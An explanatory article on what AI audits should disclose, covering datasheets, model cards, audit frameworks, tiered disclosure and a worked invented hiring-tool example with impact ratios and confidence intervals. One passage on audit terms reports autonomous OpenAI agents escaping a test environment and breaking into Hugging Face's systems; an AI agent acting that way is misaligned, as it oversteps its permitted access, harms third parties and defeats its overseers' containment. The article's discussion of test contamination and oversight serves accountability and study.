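# What AI audits should disclose: datasets, test results, risk mitigation plans and changes made afterwards

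## What an AI audit is and what documents it produces

An AI audit is a structured examination that checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria or claims and reports a conclusion. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises. An audit might test whether a tool that ranks job applicants favours men over women, or whether the developer of a large general-purpose model runs the safety checks it has advertised. The auditor is the person or body that conducts the audit, and the auditee is the company whose system or practices the auditor examines.

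Most people who depend on an AI audit take no part in it. A job applicant and a hospital buying diagnostic software, for example, both rely on systems they cannot inspect, and they can assess the auditor's judgement only through the documents the audit produces. Any document, dataset, log or record that an audit uses or produces is called an artefact. Much of the argument over disclosure is about which artefacts should exist and who should see them. This argument has become more pressing as lawmakers take an interest. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points to recent laws in New York City, California and the EU as signs of momentum towards compulsory audits and related assessments.

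### Audits, evaluations and certificates

People use the word "audit" loosely. *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), a UK government blog post, noted that it covers two different activities. Compliance audits began with checking financial statements and have since spread to tax and data protection. Bias audits come from discrimination research. The tester submits inputs and observes the outputs, for instance with two CVs of equal merit, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) keeps "audit" for technical examinations and uses "assurance" for technical and procedural checks together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal about the most capable models, uses "audit" more broadly. It allows an auditor to examine an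 organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, as long as the process is systematic and based on evidence.

An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It is a single test or set of tests of a model. In an evaluation, a developer might find that its model refuses 98% of requests for help with a cyberattack. An auditor would also want to know what refusal rate the developer had promised, whether the requests resembled those of real attackers, and whether customers get the same model that the developer tested.

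Much of the work called auditing stops at evaluation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look at how an AI component fits with the software, people and organisations around it. It took three conditions for an audit from aerospace: an independent outside auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the level of the requirement, so that a claim about a whole system needs a test of the whole system. The documents easily met the third condition because the review had selected for system-level work, but nearly 75% of the audits were internal, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Just over half produced quantitative metrics, while only 19% produced an audit summary or report. These figures are weak evidence about what commercial auditors give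 their clients, because they describe a research literature, about two-thirds of it proposals, from a search that ended in November 2024.

The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* lists certification separately from compliance audits and bias audits. In certification, a certifying body attests that a product or organisation meets a standard. An audit may supply the grounds for this, but the customer sees the certificate and not the reasoning. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, a company can obtain a certificate for its AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for handling AI. A companion standard (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. Such a certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work and does not show how a particular model did on a particular test.

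### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

A company's own account of its model is not an audit either, though auditors rely heavily on such accounts. Most of these accounts are based on two formats from 2018.

A datasheet is a structured description of a dataset's origin, contents and suitable uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a long set of questions for dataset creators, grouped under motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

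A model card does a similar job for a trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages, in nine sections, that accompanies a model on release. It covers the model's version, its intended uses, the data behind it and its known limits, among other things. The main part gives performance figures for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which had hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for its factories. The judges reasoned that because the company hired many women and many Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women.

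System cards cover a whole product rather than a single model. A product may combine several models with filters and usage rules. Developers of the most capable models now call the reports they publish about new releases system cards.

These formats give developers a lot of discretion over what to disclose. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may be unable to describe its training data and need not reveal proprietary techniques. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared several published cards and found the results uneven. One of its examples is Meta, whose card for the first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one filtered web crawl and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta disclosed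 only "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". A reader of the second card cannot tell whether Meta lacked the details or withheld them, though an auditor could in principle ask.

### Who audits, and what they examine

An AI audit can be internal, done by the company's own staff, or third-party, done by an outside body. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, argued for internal audits. They wrote that outsiders usually arrive after launch, when the system may already have harmed people, and can only send queries and read the answers, whereas employees can see training data and intermediate versions and can stop a product before release. They also conceded that internal auditors share an interest with the people they examine and may drift into managing the company's reputation. According to earlier research summarized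 in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the public and other outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent.

There is a tradeoff between an auditor's access and independence, but it is not fixed. Some outside auditors work with the company to get information. Brundage and colleagues want to make this normal for the largest developers, with independent auditors getting deep access to non-public material under strict confidentiality rules.

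Audits also differ in what they examine. Davis and colleagues describe a scheme by Mökander and others that divides audits of generative AI systems into three types. A model audit looks at the model and the data that shaped it. An application audit looks at a product in use, such as a diagnostic tool and what doctors do with its advice. A governance audit looks at the company, including how it obtains data, who may use its models and who approves a release. The level matters when reading an audit's conclusion because auditors sometimes confuse the levels. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of melanoma-detection systems that measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity. A classifier with excellent sensitivity can still do harm in a clinic where nobody checks its negatives. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the whole company for a similar reason. They say risk comes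 from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices interact, so an accurate conclusion about one part can mislead about the whole. They add that a model can do harm even if no customer uses it, since developers use their own models internally.

### One audit from scope to follow-up

Raji and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show what documents an audit produces. A consultancy is building a smile detector for a client whose photo booths should take the picture when the customer smiles, and the consultancy's internal auditors examine the detector before launch. Although the stakes are low, the audit produces many documents.

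Auditors first decide what the product is for, whom it might harm and which principles it has to meet, and record this in a scope statement. Brundage and colleagues want the statement to list exclusions too, with the reason for each, such as a lack of resources or a refusal of access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds that it should state who selected and funds the auditor, and whether the auditor earlier helped to develop or operate the system. Davis and colleagues report that when Wilson and colleagues audited the hiring platform Pymetrics, they examined a single product and left out other tools because they lacked access. A reader could easily miss such an exclusion and take the result for a verdict on the whole company.

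Before any testing, the auditors of the smile detector interview the engineers and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail so that testers know where to look. They immediately find one failure, which is that the booth will shut out people who do not smile in the expected way, including some autistic people and people from cultures where people pose differently for photos.

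Next they gather the existing documentation, including the dataset description. The detector was trained on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity faces. Its gender labels look fairly balanced, at 58.1% female, but 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, and skin tones are split roughly 86% to 14%. If documents are missing, the auditors may order the product team to write them or do it themselves. A description reconstructed for the audit is less useful than one written when the data was collected, so it helps to know the description's date.

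The auditors then try to make the detector fail, and keep the test results. The detector does worse for some under-represented groups. In the findings, the auditors compare the results with the criteria and judge whether that difference is a problem. Raji and colleagues grade each risk high, middle or low by combining its likelihood with its severity. They admit that an engineer will ask how close to equal the error rates must be, and that ethics has no agreed threshold like those in safety engineering. Brundage and colleagues ask for the reasoning behind each conclusion in enough detail that another auditor with the same access could repeat the key steps. They would let the company correct factual errors in the draft, and would keep its objections on file.

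The next document is a mitigation plan, which lists the risks found, the measure chosen for each, who is responsible and the deadline. For the photo booth, auditors and engineers agree to retrain the model with more faces from under-represented groups, to leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer switches it on, and to post a privacy notice. Raji and colleagues describe the plan as covering failures that the engineers can mitigate, so someone who reads it without the findings may never learn of a risk that nobody knew how to fix.

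The change record comes last and covers what the company altered after the audit, in which version, and whether anyone retested the alteration. The example gives the least detail on this part. Raji and colleagues propose a "design history file", modelled on the file that makers of medical devices must keep, which gathers the audit's documents so that a later reader can reconstruct the key decisions. They name no separate document for a retest, and the consultancy simply goes ahead once it has met the conditions. That may be enough for a photo booth. For large models, Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions fail. Applying that rule requires a record of changes.

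### Who reads audit documents

The auditee needs the most detail, because its engineers have to reproduce a failure before they can repair it. A regulator needs evidence relevant to a specific rule, in a form that allows comparison between companies. A customer wants to know whether the product suits its intended use and whether the audit covered the version on sale. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a system might use a model card to pursue remedies. For that purpose, a plain statement of how the tool treats people like them would help a rejected job applicant far more than a table of error rates.

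*Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, a study by Thinks Insight & Strategy for the UK government, found that most members of the public neither want nor need detailed information to trust an AI system. They rely on signals such as certification. Such a signal deserves trust only if a competent person has read the information behind it, so the finding gives little support to companies that would rather publish little, though they sometimes take comfort in it.

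Existing reports mainly serve specialists. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard template for reporting on audits, draws on interviews with 10 experts and concludes that evaluation reports assume a technical audience and that auditors use them more than policymakers do. Ten interviews is a small sample, but NTIA heard a similar complaint in its public consultation. The agency proposed describing each system at several levels of detail, an approach generally called tiered disclosure. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for whole audit reports, with the full text going to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and everyone else getting a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

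### Why disclosure is contested

Companies have real reasons to withhold audit artefacts, and the reasons differ by document. Trade secrets are mostly a concern for dataset descriptions and training details. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary queries can let outsiders infer features of a model's design, extract pieces of its training data, or use its answers to train a rival. Test data raises privacy concerns because checking for bias requires records about people, often including their race or health. Publishing findings can also create a security risk, since others could use a precise account of how an auditor got past a safeguard to do the same. Developers already withhold details of how their models might contribute to chemical or biological weapons.

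Auditors need to keep test questions secret from the developer being audited, because a developer that has them can train its model on them and raise the score without improving anything else. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest planting recognisable data in the tests so that an auditor can later detect whether a developer has trained a model on them.

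Outsiders, however, cannot check what they cannot see. Davis and colleagues observe that many industries have intellectual property to protect and still give auditors access. That is a good argument for giving AI auditors access, but it does less to settle what they may publish afterwards. Brundage and colleagues accept that much will stay confidential, with the auditor examining it on the public's behalf.

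What an audit reveals depends heavily on the terms under which the auditor works. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. These terms would allow OpenAI to remove embarrassing findings as well as security secrets, and readers of the published version could not tell which had been removed.

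## What each document lets a reader check, with a worked example

Someone who took no part in an AI audit has to judge it from four documents: the test results, the description of the data, the mitigation plan and the change record. Each can reveal errors that the others do not. For example, suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and selects candidates for interview, and an auditor checks whether it treats men and women alike. This tool and all figures about it are invented.

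### Test results

In one year the tool selected 300 of 1,000 men and 192 of 800 women, so the selection rates were 30% and 24%. Auditors of hiring tools usually compare these rates using the impact ratio. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this ratio as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For women the ratio is 0.24/0.30, or 0.80.

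That figure is exactly the threshold US regulators set in 1978. Under their "four-fifths rule", reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had selected 191 women, one fewer than it did, the ratio would have been 0.796. However, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law, and the agency responsible has proposed rescinding them. Experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, still advise employers to analyse adverse impact.

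A result this close to a threshold needs a margin of error. One common method works with the logarithm of the ratio, because the ratio itself varies lopsidedly from sample to sample. If the tool selects *a* of *n* women and *b* of *m* men, the 95% interval on the log scale is

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

For the invented tool, the square root is √(1/192 − 1/800 + 1/300 − 1/1,000), or about 0.079. The interval runs from −0.379 to −0.068 on the log scale, which converts back to ratios of about 0.68 to 0.93. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) credits Morris and Lobsenz with first proposing such intervals for hiring, in 2000. The article favors a method without logarithms except in small samples. Here that method gives nearly the same interval, 0.68 to 0.92.

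The interval treats the year's applicants as one sample from a larger pool of similar people. On that assumption, the gap between men and women is unlikely to be due to chance, because the interval excludes 1.00. The tool's long-run ratio could still be above or below 0.80. A reader who saw only "0.80, meets the four-fifths rule" could not tell either of these things.

Readers can repeat this calculation only if the auditor publishes the counts. New York City's sample table gives an impact ratio of 0.789 for Native American or Alaska Native women, based on 17 applicants, 7 of whom advanced. The log formula gives an interval of 0.44 to 1.40. Counts also let a reader compare rejection rates. The invented tool rejected 76% of women and 70% of men, a ratio of 1.09, which looks much milder than the 0.80 ratio of selection rates. Rejection rates can also show the larger gap. *Statistical Approaches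 for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* mentions an employment test that 98.60% of minority applicants and 99.95% of white applicants passed. The test easily satisfied the four-fifths rule, although minority applicants failed 28 times as often as white applicants.

An impact ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates, even when it is reported with counts and an interval. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that the ratio is convenient because auditors can calculate it without knowing who was qualified. For the same reason, a ratio close to 1.00 does not show fair treatment, since a tool that chose at random would tend to get the same result. Test results for a hiring tool should therefore include evidence on whether its selections predict job performance, or a statement that nobody has checked.

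General-purpose models are more often scored on a set of questions, but the same problem arises. *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), a short guide from the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute for people who test large language models, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its performance on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

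The institute infers this from the overlap between the two models' intervals, a convenient but crude check. In the housing article, the intervals for 60% of a sample of 200 and 48% of a sample of 257 overlap slightly, yet a direct test finds the difference statistically significant. In the institute's own example, a direct test of 83 and 87 out of 100 also finds no significant difference, so its conclusion holds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can also rest on unstated assumptions or misjudge the uncertainty.

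The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute also wants evaluators to report the purpose of the test, the model version and settings they used, how they scored the answers, and any ties they have to the developer. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, notes in its own best-practice document that another language model often does the scoring. If that model wrongly counts polite evasions as refusals, the safety score will be too high on every run. A confidence interval won't show this error, so readers need to know how many grades a person checked.

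### The description of the data

The invented tool also assessed 200 applicants whose sex the company never recorded, and it selected 90 of them. The ratio of 0.80 excludes all 200. If the 90 selected applicants were all men and the other 110 were all women, the tool would have selected 192 of 910 women and 390 of 1,090 men, and the women-to-men ratio would fall to 0.59. If the 90 were women and the 110 were men, it would have selected 282 of 890 women and 300 of 1,110 men, and the ratio would be 1.17, making men the disadvantaged group.

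Analyzing the other 1,800 records more carefully cannot narrow this range. The confidence interval does not include this uncertainty either, because it measures chance variation among people whose sex is known. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that this problem is general. When nobody has recorded group membership, the available data often fit a range of disparities, which only better proxies or extra assumptions can narrow.

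The headline ratio of about 0.80 would hold if the unlabelled applicants had the same mix of men and women as labelled applicants with the same outcome. But the tool selected 45% of the unlabelled applicants and only 27% of everyone else, which suggests that the two groups differ. Perhaps recruiters typed in the details of people recommended by employees and skipped the form that asks about sex. A mostly male workforce might recommend mostly men, and the true ratio would then be nearer 0.59. An auditor could ask why the labels are missing, but an outside reader has to rely on the description of the dataset.

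So the description must give the number of applicants with no recorded sex, how many of them the tool selected, and why the records are incomplete. New York City requires only the first of these, which would leave a range of 0.58 to 1.31. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) includes both the number of unknown records and the reason for the gaps among nine items that a fairness audit should report. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires the auditor to disclose and justify any method a company uses to guess people's sex or race, for instance from their names.

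The description also has to explain what the company has pooled. The totals of 300 men and 192 women could come from very different patterns if the tool screens for two jobs:

| Pattern | Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates within each job | Warehouse | 250 of 500 | 140 of 280 | 1.00 |
| | Office | 50 of 500 | 52 of 520 | 1.00 |
| Large gap in one job | Warehouse | 150 of 500 | 60 of 400 | 0.50 |
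| | Office | 150 of 500 | 132 of 400 | 1.10 |

Both patterns give an overall ratio of 0.80. In one, the tool selects men and women at equal rates for each job, and the overall gap appears only because more women applied for the job that is harder to get. In the other, the tool selects women for warehouse work at half the rate of men, but the office figures partly hide this in the overall ratio. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which analyses real data from the hiring platform Pymetrics, therefore argues for examining each position separately when many employers use one vendor's tool.

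The datasheet format of Gebru and colleagues covers many of the other questions a reader would ask, including how the dataset identifies subgroups, when the data were collected, whether they are a sample of something larger, and whether anyone removed records or filled in missing values. For the hiring tool, a company that deleted withdrawn applications before the audit would need to mention it, because withdrawals may be more common in one group. Dataset creators tend to skip these questions. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined public datasets and found that the sections on intended uses were the most complete, while those on collection and processing were the least. A reader of a typical public description would therefore learn little about who is missing from the data.

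### The mitigation plan

Suppose the auditor traces most of the gap to a penalty that the tool applies for breaks in employment, which more of the women had. The company responds with this plan:

| Risk | Measure | Owner | Deadline | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool selects women less often than men | Remove the penalty for employment breaks and retrain | Head of product | 31 March | On at least 3,000 new applicants, the whole 95% interval for the ratio lies above 0.80, and the men's selection rate is at least 28% |
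| Missing records hide the true ratio | Ask every applicant the same voluntary question, including those whom employees recommend | Head of recruitment | 31 January | Sex unrecorded for at most 2% of applicants, with the reason logged |

A reader can compare the risk mitigation plan with the findings to see whether the company has responded to each one. Later, the reader can check whether the company met the target it set. Without a target set in advance, the company could pick whichever figure had improved and present that as its goal.

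If the target were simply "a ratio of at least 0.90", an unchanged tool with a long-run ratio of 0.80 would still pass by luck about 7% of the time on a new batch of the original size. Requiring the whole interval to be above 0.80 makes a lucky pass much less likely, but requires more applicants.

The condition on the men's selection rate guards against raising the ratio simply by selecting fewer men. In the original data, selecting 50 fewer men would have raised it from 0.80 to 0.96 without the company interviewing one more woman. Researchers call this levelling down, and it happens in practice with some standard corrections. Tomar tested one that sets separate cut-offs for each group so that error rates match. On US census survey data, it narrowed the gap between groups defined by race and sex by 8.7 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points both across the population and for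 the worst-served group. Part of that loss is due to how accuracy was measured. On a measure that gives positive and negative cases equal weight, the losses were 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-served group. Under a plan that tracks only the gap, this correction would count as a success even though it made results less accurate for the people it should have helped.

The plan should also record which fixes the company considered and how it chose among them. When Tomar reran complete audits with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of records, the recommended fix changed in 53.8% of comparisons. Hiding some or all of the demographic labels changed it in only 37.3%. These results come from simple models and one family of survey data, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial hiring tools. They still suggest that a confident recommendation of a single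 fix can depend heavily on chance, which a reader can't detect if the plan lists only the chosen fix.

### The change record

The change record connects the plan to the product in use. For the invented tool, the entry might read as follows. Version 2.4 replaced version 2.3 on 20 March. The company removed the penalty for employment breaks because the audit had linked it to the lower selection rate for women. An outside tester then ran both versions on 3,600 new applicants whose sex was known. Each version selected 600 of the 2,000 men. Of the 1,600 women, version 2.3 selected 392 and version 2.4 selected 448. The new ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.93, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.03. Another 40 applicants had no recorded sex, and version 2.4 selected 12 of them, so the ratio could lie between 0.90 and 0.96 depending on their sex.

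The version numbers let an employer check whether it has bought the repaired tool. Running the old version on the new applicants lets a reader check whether the result improved because the tool changed or because the applicants did. Version 2.3 scored 0.80 on the original applicants and 0.82 on the new ones, while the updated version scored 0.93 on the new ones, so most of the improvement must come from the update. However, the intervals for 0.80 and 0.93 overlap, and a direct test does not establish a difference between the two results at the usual 5% level.

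A retest on the original 1,800 applicants would have cost less but proved little, especially if the company or the auditor had already published those records. To raise the ratio from 0.80 to 0.90, the developer needs the tool to select 24 more of the 800 women in that group. The developer can find something that two dozen of the rejected women share, such as a certificate from one training provider, and add a small bonus for it. This raises the ratio on the old data, but next year's applicants may not have that certificate, so the bonus may not help them.

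This can happen without the developer intending it. If a team tries twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on the old data, that version will partly fit the quirks of those applicants. The record should therefore include the source of the retest data and whether the developer had seen the data before finishing the new version.

### Reasons to withhold

Language models make this problem worse because their developers gather training text from the web, which can unintentionally include test questions posted online. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes a model's score a poor guide to how it will do on new questions. To make test data recognisable, auditors can plant a "canary string" in it, a unique sequence of characters that developers can filter out or that others can later look for in a model's output. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute regards such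 methods as useful but limited, since it is hard to keep any public text out of training sets. It adds that holding back a handful of questions achieves little, because a developer can generate many similar ones from those released and train on them. Evaluators still debate how much to hold back.

Hazardous content is a more direct reason for secrecy. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain correct answers to dangerous questions, and publishing those answers would provide the help that the test is meant to detect. The case for withholding attack methods is similar, though it weakens once the developer has fixed the flaw they exploit.

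For hiring tools, the main obstacle to disclosure is personal data. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators whether anyone could identify individuals by combining the dataset with other information, and with job applications the answer is often yes. If only one woman applied for a senior warehouse post in March and the tool rejected her, her colleagues could learn that from a table that breaks results down by job, month and sex. This weakens the case for separate figures for each job, because a finer breakdown is more useful to a careful reader but also makes individuals easier to identify.

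These arguments justify withholding only particular items. In the hiring example, the company could still publish the total number of missing records, 200, and the number of selections among them, 90. Likewise, a developer can report the number of questions in a weapons test and the confidence interval around the score without revealing the questions.

### Tiered disclosure and substitutes for raw data

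The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's version of tiered disclosure has three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and the system's developers or owners. The public should get enough to understand the results without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies may see more sensitive material under suitable controls, and developers may need the exact vulnerabilities. The guidance is non-binding advice to evaluators. It is part of a series from the same international network, which brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

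For the hiring tool, the public version could contain the plan, the change record and the counts for each job, with very small groups merged. A regulator could examine the individual records under a duty of confidentiality and confirm that the totals match. The company would get the full list of cases in which an employment break changed the outcome.

Where evaluators cannot release the data, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute suggests substitutes. One is metadata, or information about the dataset, such as how the evaluators built and validated it. A reader can use this to judge whether the test was relevant and large enough, but not whether the description is accurate. Evaluators can also publish synthetic examples, made-up items that resemble the real ones without the dangerous or private details. Five synthetic questions show a test's style and difficulty better than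 a paragraph describing them. They cannot show how often each kind of question occurs, and someone who wanted to mislead could choose examples that make the test look better than it is.

A held-out set, a portion of the test that the evaluators never publish, does more to solve the contamination problem. Suppose an evaluator randomly divides 1,000 questions into two halves and publishes one. If a later model gets 95% of the published half right and 80% of the secret half, the 15-point gap is strong evidence that it has trained on the published questions or close copies, and 80% is the better estimate of its ability. The division has to be random, or one half may simply be easier. The secret half also becomes less reliable if developers can test against it repeatedly and adjust their models to the scores. NIST has begun a similar programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting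 with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

When test questions are held out, readers have to trust whoever keeps them instead of the developer. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute considers impartial third parties, including the institutes in its own network, well suited to keeping them. They seem a reasonable choice for preventing contamination, because they gain little from a high score. The Institute says less about what happens when an evaluator withholds too much. It tells evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default and to think carefully about each exception, but it offers no procedure for readers to challenge one. With little effort, evaluators could publish a short list of what they left out, why they left out each item, and which outside body has seen the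 material. Readers could then at least tell whether a test was withheld or never run.

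## What framework authors propose for audits of decision-making systems

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups of researchers proposed what auditors and companies should record when they audit hiring tools, credit scoring, social media feeds and similar systems. Only what is recorded can later be disclosed. Most of these proposals are instructions for the people doing the audits, but two papers from 2022 focus more on who gets to read the results.

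### The documents of an internal audit

The earlier photo booth example comes from the internal audit framework that Raji and colleagues published in 2020. They call the framework SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. Their other hypothetical client is a harder case because it wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

During scoping, the product team gives the auditors its project proposal and a statement of the principles it has accepted. The auditors then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The review records who the system is likely to affect and how, and includes the views of independent specialists and people from marginalised groups. The assessment describes how the system might change the lives of the people it affects and how severe the harm could be in the setting where it will be used. The auditors barely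 interact with the system itself at this stage.

In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built what. They draw up a stakeholder map and an overview of the system, read any existing records of its development, and interview the engineers. Raji and colleagues want these interviews because a series of individually sensible decisions can produce a bad system, and performance figures may not reveal the problem. Someone building the screening tool, for example, has to decide whether to tolerate more false alarms or more missed children. A table of error rates shows the result of that decision but not who made it or why. The auditors also begin the failure modes and effects analysis at this stage.

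Artefact collection centres on an audit checklist, which lists everything the product team should have produced by then, including a datasheet and a model card. The review cannot start until the checklist is complete. Raji and colleagues warn that checklists easily turn into box-ticking and prefer questions that make engineers describe what they did. A dated checklist would be unusually useful to outside readers because it could show which records were missing when the auditors arrived and would contain few trade secrets.

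In testing, the auditors try to make the system fail. They run the screening tool on varied profiles and alter details that correlate with race or income to see whether the tool has learned biased associations. This stage produces the test results and a chart that ranks the risks.

The reflection stage produces the final risk analysis, the mitigation plan, the design history file and the summary report. The summary report condenses the history file and compares the findings with the principles from the scoping stage. For the screening tool, Raji and colleagues think the company might have to stall or cancel the project, partly because the team may be unable to carry out the mitigation plan.

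Raji and colleagues supply example templates for most of these documents, but not for the test results, the interview transcripts, the design history file or the summary report. Outsiders would probably want those four most, and each company has to devise its own format for them. The framework also has no rule on publication. Raji and colleagues say that outside auditors could later use the internal records and that companies could use them to inform users, but the company decides whether either happens.

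### How a failure modes analysis ranks risks

A failure modes and effects analysis is essentially a table. Each row describes one way the product could fail, with its causes and consequences, and engineers score the rows to decide which to deal with first. In the traditional version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likely frequency and how hard it would be to detect, then multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number".

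Here is how that might look for two failures of the child abuse screening tool, with invented scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | All three multiplied | Severity × occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a child in danger | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 | 20 |
| Flags a safe family | 7 | 6 | 3 | 126 | 42 |

The missed child ranks above the wrongly flagged family if detection counts, and below it otherwise. Staff who investigate a flagged family may well discover the mistake, but they might never learn of a child whom the tool passes over. The scores are also rough, because a severity of 10 is not literally twice as bad as a 5. Readers therefore need the separate scores and the reasons for them, since the product alone could hide a judgement that someone might reasonably dispute.

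Raji and colleagues grade failures as high, mid or low without considering how easily each one can be detected, and they give top priority to failures that are both likely and dangerous. They give no rule for a failure that is rare but deadly, which is the difficult case for a child protection tool.

The likelihood estimates are also questionable because auditors base them partly on how often a failure occurs in adversarial tests, which are chosen to provoke failures. If a tool fails on 30 of 100 inputs that an auditor designed to confuse it, its failure rate in ordinary use could be far lower, or higher if the auditor overlooked a common situation. The risk chart is hard to interpret without a description of how the auditors chose their inputs.

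Auditors update the analysis with the test results and finish it in the reflection stage. If the company keeps dated versions, a later reader can see whether a risk dropped from high to mid and what evidence justified the change.

### Turning principles into criteria

Auditors assessing a system for "fairness" or "transparency" need a way to tell whether it meets the principle. Two European proposals are meant to provide one, but they differ considerably in how detailed they are.

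*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) is a procedure for companies preparing for the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft at the time. It produces three documents, each for different readers. The most detailed is an internal review protocol with 40 items that follow a system from design to retirement. Each item specifies the supporting evidence and who must supply it. For instance, the data scientist must identify patterns of failure and supply a failure modes analysis as evidence. The product owner must say how often the company updates the system and provide documentation of changes to the model.

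Most items are statements for the respondent to confirm, such as "Key failure modes have been addressed", often with a short description as support. This is close to the yes-or-no format that Raji and colleagues warn about. Depending on how conscientious they are, respondents could complete the same item with a full account of each failure and its repair or with a single sentence. The respondents are all company staff, from the data scientist to the senior manager responsible for AI, though an outside certifier can also use the protocol.

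The second document, the summary datasheet, is the company's entry in an EU database of high-risk systems. Despite its name, it does not describe a dataset. It gives contact details, the system's purpose, whether it is on the market, any certificates and similar facts. Floridi and colleagues say it also summarises the system's performance, but none of its twelve items is a test result.

The third is an external scorecard for customers and other interested people, with four boxes for purpose, values, data and governance. In the example, a fictional company's scorecard for a product recommendation system lists fairness among the company's values, discloses that the system uses gender and age, and gives an address for complaints and the date of the next update. It doesn't show whether the recommendations differ between men and women. Floridi and colleagues suggest adding a numerical risk score,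 but readers could hardly question the score without seeing the tests behind it.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS, calls for developers to put much more of their reasoning in writing. Its assessment catalogue covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the developer first rates the damage that a failure could do as low, medium or high. The developer can skip any dimension rated low, but reliability can never be rated low. An assessor should check these ratings early, because a company that wrongly rated fairness as low for a hiring tool would not have to document anything more about fairness.

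For the remaining dimensions, the developer identifies the risks, sets objectives, and chooses criteria that would show whether the system meets those objectives. Where possible, a criterion should be a metric with a target range. The catalogue contains no universal thresholds because the right threshold depends on the use. Poretschkin and colleagues cite a German standards document that recommends a machine translation quality score of at least 35 out of 100 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. The developer of a hiring tool might choose the impact ratio, and would then have to justify both the metric and its target.

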